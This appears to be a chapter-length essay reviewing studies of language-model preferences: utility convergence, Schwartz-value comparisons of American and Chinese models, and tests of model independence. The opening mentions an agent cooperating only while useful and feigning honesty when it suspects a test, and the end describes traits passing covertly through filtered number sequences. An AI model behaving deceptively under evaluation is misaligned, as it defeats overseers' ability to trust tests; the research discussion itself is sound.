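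Two precautions would make any of these tests more informative. First, the agent should have to give up something small to get what it seeks, because the paperclip example shows that almost anything can have some tiny remaining use. Second, the agent should have time to adjust, because it may keep following a routine it learned in training, just as a person who grew up poor may go on saving string long after becoming rich. A habit will probably fade once it stops being useful, while a final value should last.

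The same test applies to good behaviour. Bostrom warns that an agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people while this helped, and turn on them when it no longer did. To test for this, we would have to remove the rewards of cooperating, as with the shopkeeper whose customer will never find out he was cheated. That is difficult with an intelligent agent, because if it suspects a test, it still has something to gain by appearing honest.

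## Language models whose preferences grow more alike

Language models from competing companies seem to agree more and more about which outcomes are better, at least when forced to choose. Mazeika and colleagues reported this in February 2025 and called it *utility convergence*. The models came from seven developers, but all seven trained them on large amounts of human text and then turned them into polite assistants, so shared origin and shared design are obvious alternative explanations to independent convergence.

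### From choices to utilities

The experiment used 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some were personal, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others concerned the world, such as a 10 percent fall in global poverty or an asteroid that devastates the Earth. Mazeika and colleagues gave a model two outcomes at a time and had it answer only "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. They usually repeated each question ten times. They tested 18 open models, which anyone can download, and five proprietary ones.

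500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, and asking about every pair would take too many queries. The researchers therefore started with a random selection of pairs, made a first estimate of the utilities, and then focused on pairs whose estimated utilities were close and which they had rarely compared.

To turn the choices into utilities, they fitted a *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is then

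P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a kayak has a mean utility of 1, a horse has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and the model should choose the kayak about 84 percent of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce all the recorded choices.

This worked better for more capable models. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 percent.

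### How the similarity rises

Mazeika and colleagues then ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects, and calculated the cosine similarity between the utilities of every pair. High-scoring models had utilities more similar to each other's than low-scoring models did. They also compared each model with the four models closest to it in MMLU score and calculated the standard deviation of their utilities for each outcome. The standard deviation fell as scores rose.

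They describe both trends without giving an average similarity for weak or strong models or a margin of error, so it's hard to say how large the effect is. Another of their tests, in which a language model answered as various American politicians, gives some idea of how to interpret the similarity scores. The model's utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and at 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The method can therefore detect strong disagreement.

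They also measured utilities for 150 proposed US policies, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and found that most of the models clustered politically. This is more informative than agreement about asteroids, because Americans disagree about these policies and the normative profile can't explain the clustering as easily.

Galton's problem applies here too. The 23 models form 253 pairs, but many of the models are closely related. An appendix lists 33 chat models used in most of the experiments, and 23 of those belong to two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Mazeika and colleagues report that the trend held across model families, which helps, but seven developers are still a small sample.

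### Other explanations for the trend

Developers make a chat model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict a large body of text. In *post-training*, the developer shapes it into an assistant with examples, ratings or rewards. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining text causes the convergence. They reason that large models also come to represent facts in similar ways, so their evaluations may become more similar too. This hypothesis is reasonable, but they didn't test it. A test would have required models with different pretraining text.

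Post-training could produce the same trend. All 33 models on the list are chat models, and their developers had similar ideas about how an assistant should answer. The experiment with politicians makes this explanation plausible. If one model can answer as either Sanders or Trump, pretraining has equipped it to express many value systems, and something else must select its default. Further training can change that default. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 choices made by simulated American citizens, its agreement with the citizens on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. If developers have become better at reaching similar targets, their models' answers would grow more alike regardless of the text used in pretraining.

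*Distillation*, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, is a form of transmission. The Chinese company DeepSeek made one of its small models by training a Qwen model on answers from its own much larger one. Newer models tend to have higher MMLU scores, so if they have also learned more from each other, distillation could make similarity rise with score. The list includes both Llama 2 from 2023 and models from late 2024, so release date may partly explain a trend that looks like an effect of ability.

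Models' rankings may also converge because the models learn more about the world, even if their values never change. For example, one of the 500 outcomes is that the Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2 percent to fight inflation. A weak model may be unable to predict the effects, and so rank this outcome differently from a strong model with the same values.

Finally, stronger models answer more consistently, and noise lowers correlations and cosines and inflates the second measure. Suppose the models' true utilities for some outcome have a variance of 0.1, and noise adds 0.4 among weak models but only 0.05 among strong ones. The observed standard deviation would be 0.71 among the weak models and 0.39 among the strong ones, although the two groups disagree equally. Falling noise would make both measures show more similarity, so neither confirms the other.

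### Correcting for noise

Spearman's correction requires the reliability of each model's utilities, which a researcher could estimate by collecting a second, equally large set of choices with the questions reworded. Suppose two weak models each have a reliability of 0.5 and their utilities correlate at 0.40, while two strong models each have a reliability of 0.95 and their utilities correlate at 0.85. The corrected correlations are 0.80 and 0.89, so most of the apparent convergence would be due to noise in the weak models' utilities, but some of it would be real.

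Mazeika and colleagues did part of this work by changing the language, punctuation, wording and option labels in prompts to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and found that the utilities stayed highly correlated. But the correction depends mostly on the weakest models, where noise is greatest, and neither of these two models is among them.

Even a perfect correction for noise would not remove stable misunderstandings or the preferences that nearly everyone shares. The analysis would also have to subtract a human normative profile and check whether the remaining preferences still grow more alike. It should compare only models from different developers and calculate its margin of error from the number of developers, not the number of model pairs. Comparing large and small models released at the same time would help separate the effect of ability from that of release date.

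### Preferred outcomes that don't improve the work

All of this assumes that the fitted utilities describe values. We might doubt this assumption if a model's choices between A and B were unrelated to everything else it did.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for such a connection in seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. They first fitted utilities to the models' choices about saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals, and adopting policies. The choices were far from random, since the utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of those left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and topic.

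Then they gave the models writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. They told each model that if its piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged which piece was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised. The table shows how often they preferred the piece written for the top-third outcome in each comparison, leaving out ties.

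| Comparison | First version preferred | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome, against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6% |
| Added plea to do well, against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3% |

The highly ranked outcomes made no clear difference to the models' work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a simple plea for effort helped in 25 of them. A larger gap in utility didn't help either, nor did letting the models reason before they wrote an essay. Since the plea improved their work, the models weren't already doing their best.

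This is strong evidence that the utilities don't work as incentives for writing well, but a value needn't work that way. A conscientious translator does equally good work for a charity she loves and one that bores her, and post-training rewards models for good work whatever cause it serves. The models may also not have treated the sponsor as real. Neither point fully explains why harmful outcomes made the writing worse. Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this may be a trained aversion that affects behaviour while the rest of the ranking doesn't.

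Utilities do predict some behaviour closer to the original questions, where a model has to choose or recommend something. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. In Mazeika and colleagues' own test, the largest models gave their highest-utility answer to more than 60 percent of open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire.

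### Improved outcomes that lose

If an agent prefers a decent flat to a holiday, it should also prefer an excellent flat to the same holiday. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 "ladders," each made of seven versions of one of the original 500 or so outcomes. The versions ran from worst to best, varying in quality or severity but not quantity. Models chose between every version and each of the same 30 other statements, with 20 trials per pair. A coherent model should choose a better version over those statements at least as often as it chooses a worse one.

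Across 16 models and settings, an average of only 59.5 percent of the sequences passed this test. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time, but their choices in other comparisons didn't consistently reflect that preference.

The test is strict, because a single dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. If dips occurred independently at each of the six steps, a rate of about 8 percent per step would produce the average score. The sequences mostly rose, and a simple statistical model that used a version's place on the ladder predicted new choices well. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome and one in which it didn't, the prediction ranked them correctly 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.4 percent when Ajayi and colleagues shuffled the versions. So the models' preferences have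 a clear direction but many local errors, and a fitted utility function can describe most of their choices and still be wrong about small improvements.

Larger models didn't consistently do better. The table gives the pass rates for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

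All three models did better with time to reason, and the middle-sized one did best in both columns. This is some evidence against the idea that coherence simply grows with scale. However, these are all recent models from one company, while Mazeika and colleagues compared models from tiny to very large.

The biggest contrast was between two versions of GLM-4.5, a Chinese model. The version with only pretraining passed 10.1 percent of the time, and the post-trained version passed 79.5 percent. Much of this difference may come from the scoring rather than from post-training creating coherent values. Ajayi and colleagues scored the pretrained version from its internal probabilities and the post-trained version from its actual answers. Even a tiny dip in the probabilities counts as a failure, while a model that gives the same answer at every step passes. The pretrained version's sequences also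 followed a rising pattern about as closely as the post-trained version's.

### One ranking or several

A single utility function may also be the wrong description of a model that switches between rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open models on four sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway self-driving car should sacrifice, which US city was larger, and which radioactive isotope lasted longer.

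The first test was whether any single ranking with random noise could explain the answers. If the noise is the same for every item, and a model picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time, then it should pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time. The models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

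This alone doesn't refute the Thurstonian model, which allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 4. The formula predicts that A beats B 99 percent of the time and B beats C 69 percent of the time, but that A beats C only 84 percent of the time. A single ranking can therefore break the rule, but it can't produce a cycle. Chawla and colleagues give an example of a cycle, in which the language model GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

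They then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five rankings. On items left out of the fitting, this model usually predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains for the car dilemmas and the isotopes. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.57 for human answers.

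Chawla and colleagues compare a language model to a parliament, with several value systems taking turns to answer. That may be right for moral questions, but the isotope task is evidence against applying the comparison more generally, because four models needed more than one ranking there even though isotope lifetimes have nothing to do with values. In the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. Some of the extra rankings in the moral task may also reflect confusion. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking in three of the four tasks, so language models don't always need several.

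When a model has several rankings, averaging them can give a misleading picture of convergence. GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.6 35B had similar overall rankings of whom to sacrifice, although some of their underlying rankings differed. Other pairs of models had different overall rankings but shared an underlying one. The cosine similarity between two models' average utilities would not reveal either pattern.

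### Asking for the size of a preference

Cosine similarity uses the distances between utilities as well as their order, so it matters whether those distances are stable. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this with dollar values in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a person's tastes in flights, apartments or hotels. In one kind of question, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In another, they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another offer.

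The answers should be consistent with each other. If the person would pay $400 for one flight and $340 for another, and both have the same listed price, the second should have to become $60 cheaper to be equally appealing. Ford and colleagues asked 300 such questions 15 times each and checked whether any set of dollar values could account for a model's average answers. They divided the questions into nine groups by product and by the person described. No model was consistent in all nine groups, and five of the six were inconsistent in every group.

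The models' answers to the two kinds of question clearly differed in 41.7 to 87.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2.1 to 12.5 percent, the answers favoured opposite offers. With the best possible set of values, the typical error was 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the price for flights and apartments, but 18.9 to 44.9 percent for hotels. Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest error for hotels but failed in the fewest groups, probably because its answers varied so much that real inconsistencies were harder to detect.

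These models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the results don't directly concern the models' own values. People's answers about what they would pay also depend on the wording, and Ford and colleagues didn't test people for comparison. Still, when the question changed, the order of two options stayed the same much more often than the distance between them did, so a rank correlation is probably safer than a cosine for claims about convergence.

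### What remains of the claim

None of the 2026 tests repeated the comparison between similarity and MMLU score, so they neither confirm nor refute the trend, but they do limit what it could be about. Language models have fairly stable preferences when asked to choose, and in early 2025 those stated preferences were more alike among stronger chat models. It is much less certain that the models share trade-offs, because small improvements and changes of question disturb the fitted utilities, and even less certain that they share goals that guide their work.

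Chawla and colleagues provide one example of how models compare once the easy questions are removed. Gemma 3 12B and the newer, larger Gemma 4 31B come from the same developer, but their overall rankings of whom a car should sacrifice correlated at only 0.06. Gemma 4's ranking correlated at 0.68 with the one that best described most human answers. If other models also move towards the human majority as they improve, they will grow more alike, with human judgments as the common source of their agreement.

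## American and Chinese models that choose alike

In January 2026, Huang and colleagues reported that ten language models, five American and five Chinese, gave advice that reflected nearly identical values. Every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or 1.00, while pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Most of this difference between models and people could come from how the study measured values, so the correlations may not show that rival American and Chinese companies have built the same value system.

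### Schwartz's ten values

The study used a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts the things people value into ten types.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself), stimulation (novelty and excitement) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (personal success), power (status and control) |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition |
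| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to us), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

The tenth value, hedonism, falls between openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz arranges the ten in a circle where neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones conflict. Someone who cares a lot about power, for example, usually cares less about universalism.

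In 1992 Schwartz published tests of the theory in 20 countries. People rated the importance of specific values such as wealth and equality, and he plotted the values, placing those that the same people cared about close together. The ten types of values appeared in most samples, in roughly the predicted order around the circle. A 2022 study of 49 cultural groups found the same order, with small deviations in most groups.

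This is evidence that people in many countries face the same conflicts among values, but they could still resolve them in opposite ways. In 2001, however, Schwartz and Anat Bardi found that average priorities are also much alike. In samples from more than 50 countries, benevolence, self-direction and universalism were usually the most important of the ten values, and power, tradition and stimulation the least. We would therefore expect models trained on human text to share many of these priorities.

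### Advice for strangers

Huang and colleagues collected 3,000 Reddit posts in which people described problems with work, money, education, relationships or ethics. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions for every post, one for each value. The researchers divided each post's 20 actions among five questions with four options each, which made 15,000 questions in total. Two experts checked 50 of the questions and identified the action meant to express a given value 91.3 percent of the time.

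In the published example, a parent complains that her son's father is taking the boy to play on a bouncy castle at his new partner's house, even though they had agreed to discuss such introductions first. She could insist on being consulted about all future plans, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on the boy's enjoyment, or remind the father of the family's traditions.

Nine of the models answered all 15,000 questions, in five wordings, but Grok-4 answered only a tenth of them because it was slow and expensive to run. Of the 55 Americans who took part, 47 passed enough attention checks to be included, and each answered about 107 questions. Huang and colleagues then calculated how often each model or person chose each of the ten values, and correlated these lists of ten numbers.

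The models and the people also completed a standard questionnaire, rating how well each of 40 short descriptions of a person fitted them. The models' answers agreed a little less here. Gemini's average correlation with the other models was 0.70, and every pair without Gemini had a correlation above 0.85. The questionnaire answers predicted choices in the Reddit scenarios poorly, with a correlation of 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

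### Ten averages and 15,000 answers

Two models can have the same averages and still disagree on most questions. Suppose every question offers benevolence, self-direction, achievement and power, and two models each choose them 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of the time. If their choices on individual questions are otherwise unrelated, they will pick the same option only 36.5 percent of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025), even though their profiles correlate at 1.

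Huang and colleagues have some evidence of closer agreement. The models' profiles stayed similar within each of the five subjects, and all the models changed the priority they gave some values when the subject was relationships or ethics. But the researchers didn't report how often two models chose the same action for the same post.

The wording of the options is a more serious problem. Most people would probably recommend the meeting about the bouncy castle, whatever they valued most, because it is sensible advice. Insisting on being consulted, which is presumably the option for power, sounds pushy. If GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 tended to make benevolence sound reasonable and power sound unpleasant, almost anyone would choose benevolence more often, and the high correlations would be an artefact of the wording. Huang and colleagues checked that four of the models didn't favour one writer's options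 over the other's, but that check can't detect a bias that both writers share. The instructions also asked for the "most appropriate" or best action, so the answers may reflect ideas about good advice more than the models' own priorities.

The human results support this suspicion. Although individual people varied widely, their average profile also correlated at 0.99 with the models' average. The models may have learned typical human priorities, or the same options may appeal to nearly everyone. In either case, a correlation of 0.99 between an American and a Chinese model doesn't show that the two are especially alike, because both match the average American participant about as well.

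A partial correlation would show whether the models share anything beyond the human average, but the published figures are rounded too coarsely to calculate one. Suppose two models each correlate at exactly 0.99 with the human average. Their partial correlation is 0.30 if they correlate at 0.986 with each other, and 0.70 if they correlate at 0.994. The paper rounds to two decimals, so it would report both 0.986 and 0.994 as 0.99.

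### Why people look more varied

The people's profiles were also much noisier. For a value that someone chooses 10 percent of the time, the standard error (the typical error from having a limited number of answers) is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / number of answers)

This comes to about 2.9 percentage points for 107 answers and 0.24 for 15,000. If the true rates for the ten values have a standard deviation of 5 points, two people with identical values would correlate at about 0.75 on average, and two models with identical values at 0.998.

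Huang and colleagues chose 107 questions to keep the margin of error within 15 points when estimating how often a person chooses a value that is on offer. That margin is very wide, since someone choosing at random would pick the value 25 percent of the time. It has little effect on the average of 47 people but greatly affects a comparison of two individuals.

Noise alone could hardly produce a correlation of −0.79 between two people with the same values, so some of the participants probably disagreed. But the lowest correlation is a poor summary of human disagreement, because 47 people form 1,081 pairs and ten models form only 45. Even if the 47 people had answered at random, we would expect three or four pairs to correlate at −0.79 or below. The median correlation would be a better guide.

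### A fairer comparison

To test whether the models agree more than people do, researchers should compare answers to the same questions and measure how often two agents choose the same option. They could then correct for chance as CAPA does, but use the agreement between two randomly chosen people as the baseline.

If 80 percent of people choose the meeting about the bouncy castle, 10 percent choose another option and 5 percent choose each of the remaining two, two people picked at random will agree 65.5 percent of the time. Two models that agree on 75 percent of such questions would score (0.75 − 0.655)/(1 − 0.655), or about 0.28. A score of 0.28 means the models share some tendency beyond the one people share, but their values are far from identical.

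The comparison should also equalize the noise in the models' and the people's results. Each person and model would answer the same questions twice, with the options reordered the second time, to show how often they choose the same answer. Huang and colleagues' participants often changed their answers to repeated questions, so two people with identical values might often disagree too. To compare profiles, the researchers could draw 107 answers at random from each model, calculate the correlations, and repeat this many times.

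Finally, the options need to be equally appealing. People could write them, and a separate group could rate how reasonable each one sounds, so that a sensible option for power is paired with an equally sensible one for benevolence. Both groups should include people from China and the United States. If a model's nationality matters, two Chinese models should agree more often with each other than with American ones.

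Part of this can be done now, because Huang and colleagues have published their raw results. The human baseline would need new data, since 47 people giving 107 answers each produce only about 5,000 answers for 15,000 questions.

### Averages that agree while choices don't

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) provides the closest existing evidence. Wasson, Song and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and China's DeepSeek, pairs of short stories and asked which story described the worse wrong. Each story violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or not causing physical harm. The stories came in six sets, ranging from the most to the least severe. Every model judged each pair in both orders, making 12 sets of choices per model.

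When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models ranked the principles in nearly the same order. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people in an earlier study did, and no other principle differed by more than one place. DeepSeek's ranking differed from GPT-5.2's only in the order of two neighbouring principles.

The separate sets were much less orderly. Only 36 of the 60 fitted a single ranking when the model had to follow it just half the time for each pair, and only eight did when the model had to follow it at least 90 percent of the time. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the way the choices violated a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of these, physical harm fell from first place to sixth in Grok's ranking.

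Wasson and colleagues call the shared ranking an artefact of averaging. That is a little too strong, because averaging over both orders is a standard way to cancel a preference for whichever story comes first, and can reveal a weak but real tendency. They also tested the models without letting them reason first. But their results show that models can share an average ranking without deciding particular cases alike, a possibility that Huang and colleagues' ten averages leave open.

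Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, found a similar mix of agreement and instability in GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models. The models chose among six actions in each of 1,079 dilemmas, mostly picking those based on care and fairness and rarely those based on loyalty or sanctity (respect for what is pure or holy). But when they judged one action at a time, GPT-4o accepted sanctity fairly often, and a Llama model rejected the appeals to authority that it had often chosen from a longer list. Neither result is strictly a contradiction, since we can accept an option without preferring it, or pick the least bad of six without finding it acceptable. GPT-4o also wrote the options, and Jotautaitė and colleagues admit that it is hard to make all six equally compelling.

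An earlier study, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025), used a method from economics to test whether a stable set of preferences could explain models' moral choices. In October 2024, Seror repeatedly offered 39 models different menus of answers to five moral questions. Seven models fit stable preferences better than 95 percent of simulated random choosers did, whereas luck alone would produce about two. Most models seemed to prefer answers near the middle of the scale. Seror also mixed the seven models' choices and sorted them into groups with compatible preferences. Any two models landed in the same group only 24 to 48 percent of the time. He concluded that the models share a common core but differ in meaningful ways.

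### Which people the models resemble

Huang and colleagues had no Chinese participants, so they couldn't test whether Chinese models answer like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, using ten models from each country. They compared the models' answers with those of about 1,000 people on a moral questionnaire and about 5,200 people on 19 items from the World Values Survey, such as whether divorce is justifiable. They compared answers item by item, so they could also find out where the differences came from.

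The models resembled Americans more than Chinese people on both surveys. On the World Values Survey items, their average similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese made little difference. Like the American respondents, the models gave high ratings to statements about caring for others, were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and were less accepting of parents hitting their children. The two populations differ on these questions, so values common to all humans can't explain the result.

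*Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) also reports that Chinese and Western models take the same side in many dilemmas, such as favouring truth over loyalty and the community over the individual. But agreement can depend on the language and the topic. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek judged institutional dilemmas more strictly than four Western models did when asked in Mandarin, with an average acceptability rating of 2.36 against 2.84. The gap was about half as large in English. DeepSeek was more permissive than the Western models on interpersonal dilemmas in Mandarin, but this difference almost disappeared in a second study.

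The models resemble Americans more than Chinese people, but their moral judgments still differ from those of typical Americans. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate the wrongness of acts in 116 short scenarios and compared their ratings with the averages from a representative American sample. The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as the Americans, but judged harm, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity less harshly.

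Removing the human average also revealed differences between developers. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty and formed a separate cluster. The models from DeepSeek, Meta and xAI were closer to the American average than most of the newer ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the models didn't divide by country. Kirgis calls his results preliminary because they rest on one human sample and a fairly small set of questions.

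The largest of these studies, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models, with 625 different background situations for each question. It converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values and compared them with the scores of about 95,000 people. The models occupied a narrow region, which the paper variously describes as within human value space, at its edge and outside it. The closed American and Chinese models were on average 0.98 from the human mean, compared with a human benchmark of 0.53.

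About half of the 21 models examined more closely also varied less than any national population. That comparison is misleading because a model's variation came from changes in the prompt, while a nation's came from differences between people. A single person answering under 625 conditions might also vary little.

The two studies that used Schwartz's values also reached different results about what the models value. Stimulation ranked first for nine of Zhang and colleagues' 12 closed models, including GPT-4o, but most of the models that answered Huang and colleagues' questionnaire, a group that also included GPT-4o, showed little preference for it. Zhang and colleagues had to judge which survey answers indicated which value, and a different assignment might have shifted all the models' results together. Models can therefore look alike under each of two methods even when the methods give conflicting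 results about their values.

### Two countries, overlapping sources

The models agree most robustly on a broad order of priorities. Models from both countries tend to put preventing harm above loyalty, whether they rate acts, compare wrongs or choose among actions. Sanctity's place in this order is unsettled. Jotautaitė and colleagues' models rarely chose it, but four of the five models in Wasson and colleagues' study ranked violations of it as the second or third worst. The shared lean towards liberal American answers also seems fairly robust, though its strength varies by developer. There is much less evidence that the models make the same trade-offs or reach the same decision in a particular case.

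Even the robust part of the agreement isn't evidence that Chinese and American developers arrived at these values independently. Haslett and colleagues point out that about half of the text on the web is in English, and that developers everywhere train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which would raise the models' scores on caring for others. They also mention OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of GPT models. If it did, some of the agreement was passed from one model to another. The developers don't publish their training data, so Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about which of these causes matters most. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit posts may have been in the models' training data, and other people's replies could have been there too.

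If the ten models' departures from the human average correlate at 0.5, they count as only 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent models under the formula for the effective number of cases. Adding five more models from China with the same correlation would raise this only to about 1.9. A company's location is a poor guide to what its model learned from, and training records or a test of the model's ancestry would be better.

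## Testing whether two models are independent

A language model's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it responds to text. A developer can take another company's published weights and train them a little further, which is a kind of *fine-tuning*. The new model starts with whatever values the original had. Models can also be related in three less direct ways, and each calls for different evidence.

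| Relationship | Explanation of any agreement | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| One model started from the other's weights, or both from a third model's | Shared origin | The weights themselves |
| One model learned from the other's outputs (distillation) | Transmission | Traits that passed from one to the other |
| Both learned from overlapping text | Shared origin | Unusual errors that both make |
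| Both have the same architecture, or layout of calculations | Shared design | Untrained networks with that architecture |

Several of these can apply at once. The small DeepSeek model that began as Qwen inherited Qwen's weights but learned from DeepSeek's answers.

### Family trees drawn from next words

Biologists estimate how closely two populations are related by comparing how common each variant of a gene is in each of them. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, applied this method to language models. A model plays the part of a population, the opening of a text plays the part of a gene, and the *tokens* (words or pieces of words) that could come next are the gene's variants. If P₁(a|g) is how often the first model continues text g with token a, the similarity between two models is

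S = ΣP₁(a|g)P₂(a|g) / √[ΣP₁(a|g)² × ΣP₂(a|g)²]

where the sums cover every text and token. This is cosine similarity again, with probabilities in place of utilities. The genetic distance is −log S, which is 0 for models with identical habits.

Suppose we compare three models using only the text "The train was." Model A continues it with "late" 80 percent of the time and "full" 20 percent. Model B's figures are 60 and 40, and model C's are 10 and 90. A and B have a similarity of 0.94 and a distance of 0.06, while A and C have a similarity of 0.35 and a distance of 1.06.

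Yax and colleagues found that having each model complete 128 texts, 32 times each, gave a good balance of accuracy and cost. They took the texts from collections of mathematics and computer code and cut each one off partway through a line. The texts have to allow different completions. Every model completes "May the force be with" the same way, so that text doesn't help tell them apart. A standard genetics program then turns the distances between models into a tree.

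The tree grouped most of the 111 open and 45 closed models by family. In a stricter check, Yax and colleagues used nine models descended from Mistral 7B or closely related to it, whose makers had disclosed which model came from which. Given only the five most recent of these, the program reproduced the true pattern of branches. When the texts were computer code, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place.

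The main weakness is that models trained on similar data can look as if they share an ancestor. OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW come from different organisations, but the tree places them close together, apparently because each was trained on a version of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The tree also misplaces parent models, because it uses methods from biology that assume ancestors are extinct. Mistral 7B is the parent of OpenChat 3.5, but it appears at the tip of its own branch, as a cousin would. Chat services also add hidden text to whatever the user types, so two models given the same prompt may be completing different texts.

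Genetic distance also predicted about half of the variation in models' scores on standard tests, so the distance may partly reflect ability. And the program will draw a tree from any set of distances, even if none of the models is related. To show that two particular models have a common ancestor, we need a statistical test.

### Comparing the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test for models whose weights are public. Each layer of a neural network contains thousands of *hidden units*, which each do a small calculation. The test relies on the fact that the order of these units is arbitrary. If we swap the third unit with the seventh and move their connections too, the network behaves exactly as it did before.

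Training starts from random weights, so the order of the units in one model is unrelated to the order in another that started separately. But in a fine-tuned copy, the seventh unit still corresponds to the seventh unit of the original. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units are in the same order. With five units, the orders would match by chance once in 120 times, and with thousands the chance is negligible. The test gives the exact probability of such a match arising by chance, and it remains valid whatever text the models learned from.

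Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, and it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its ancestor, Llama 2.

Someone who wanted to hide a copy could shuffle its units after training. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that lines the units up before comparing them. It doesn't give exact probabilities, but it reliably separated related from unrelated pairs of models, and it works when the architectures differ. They used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

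Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if their training started from separate random weights, even if they learned from the same text or one learned from the other's answers. Their test would link the small DeepSeek model to Qwen, but would not detect that it learned from the larger DeepSeek model. So if the test finds no link, that rules out copied weights but no other source of agreement. Outsiders also can't run the test on closed models, because the developers keep the weights secret.

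### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

If one model learned from another's outputs, we might hope to find out whether it picked up values by reading those outputs. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that this isn't enough. Their main experiment, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, had four steps:

1. Tell a model that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
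2. Have the teacher write sequences of numbers, and throw out any answer that refers to owls.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers. This is the student.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

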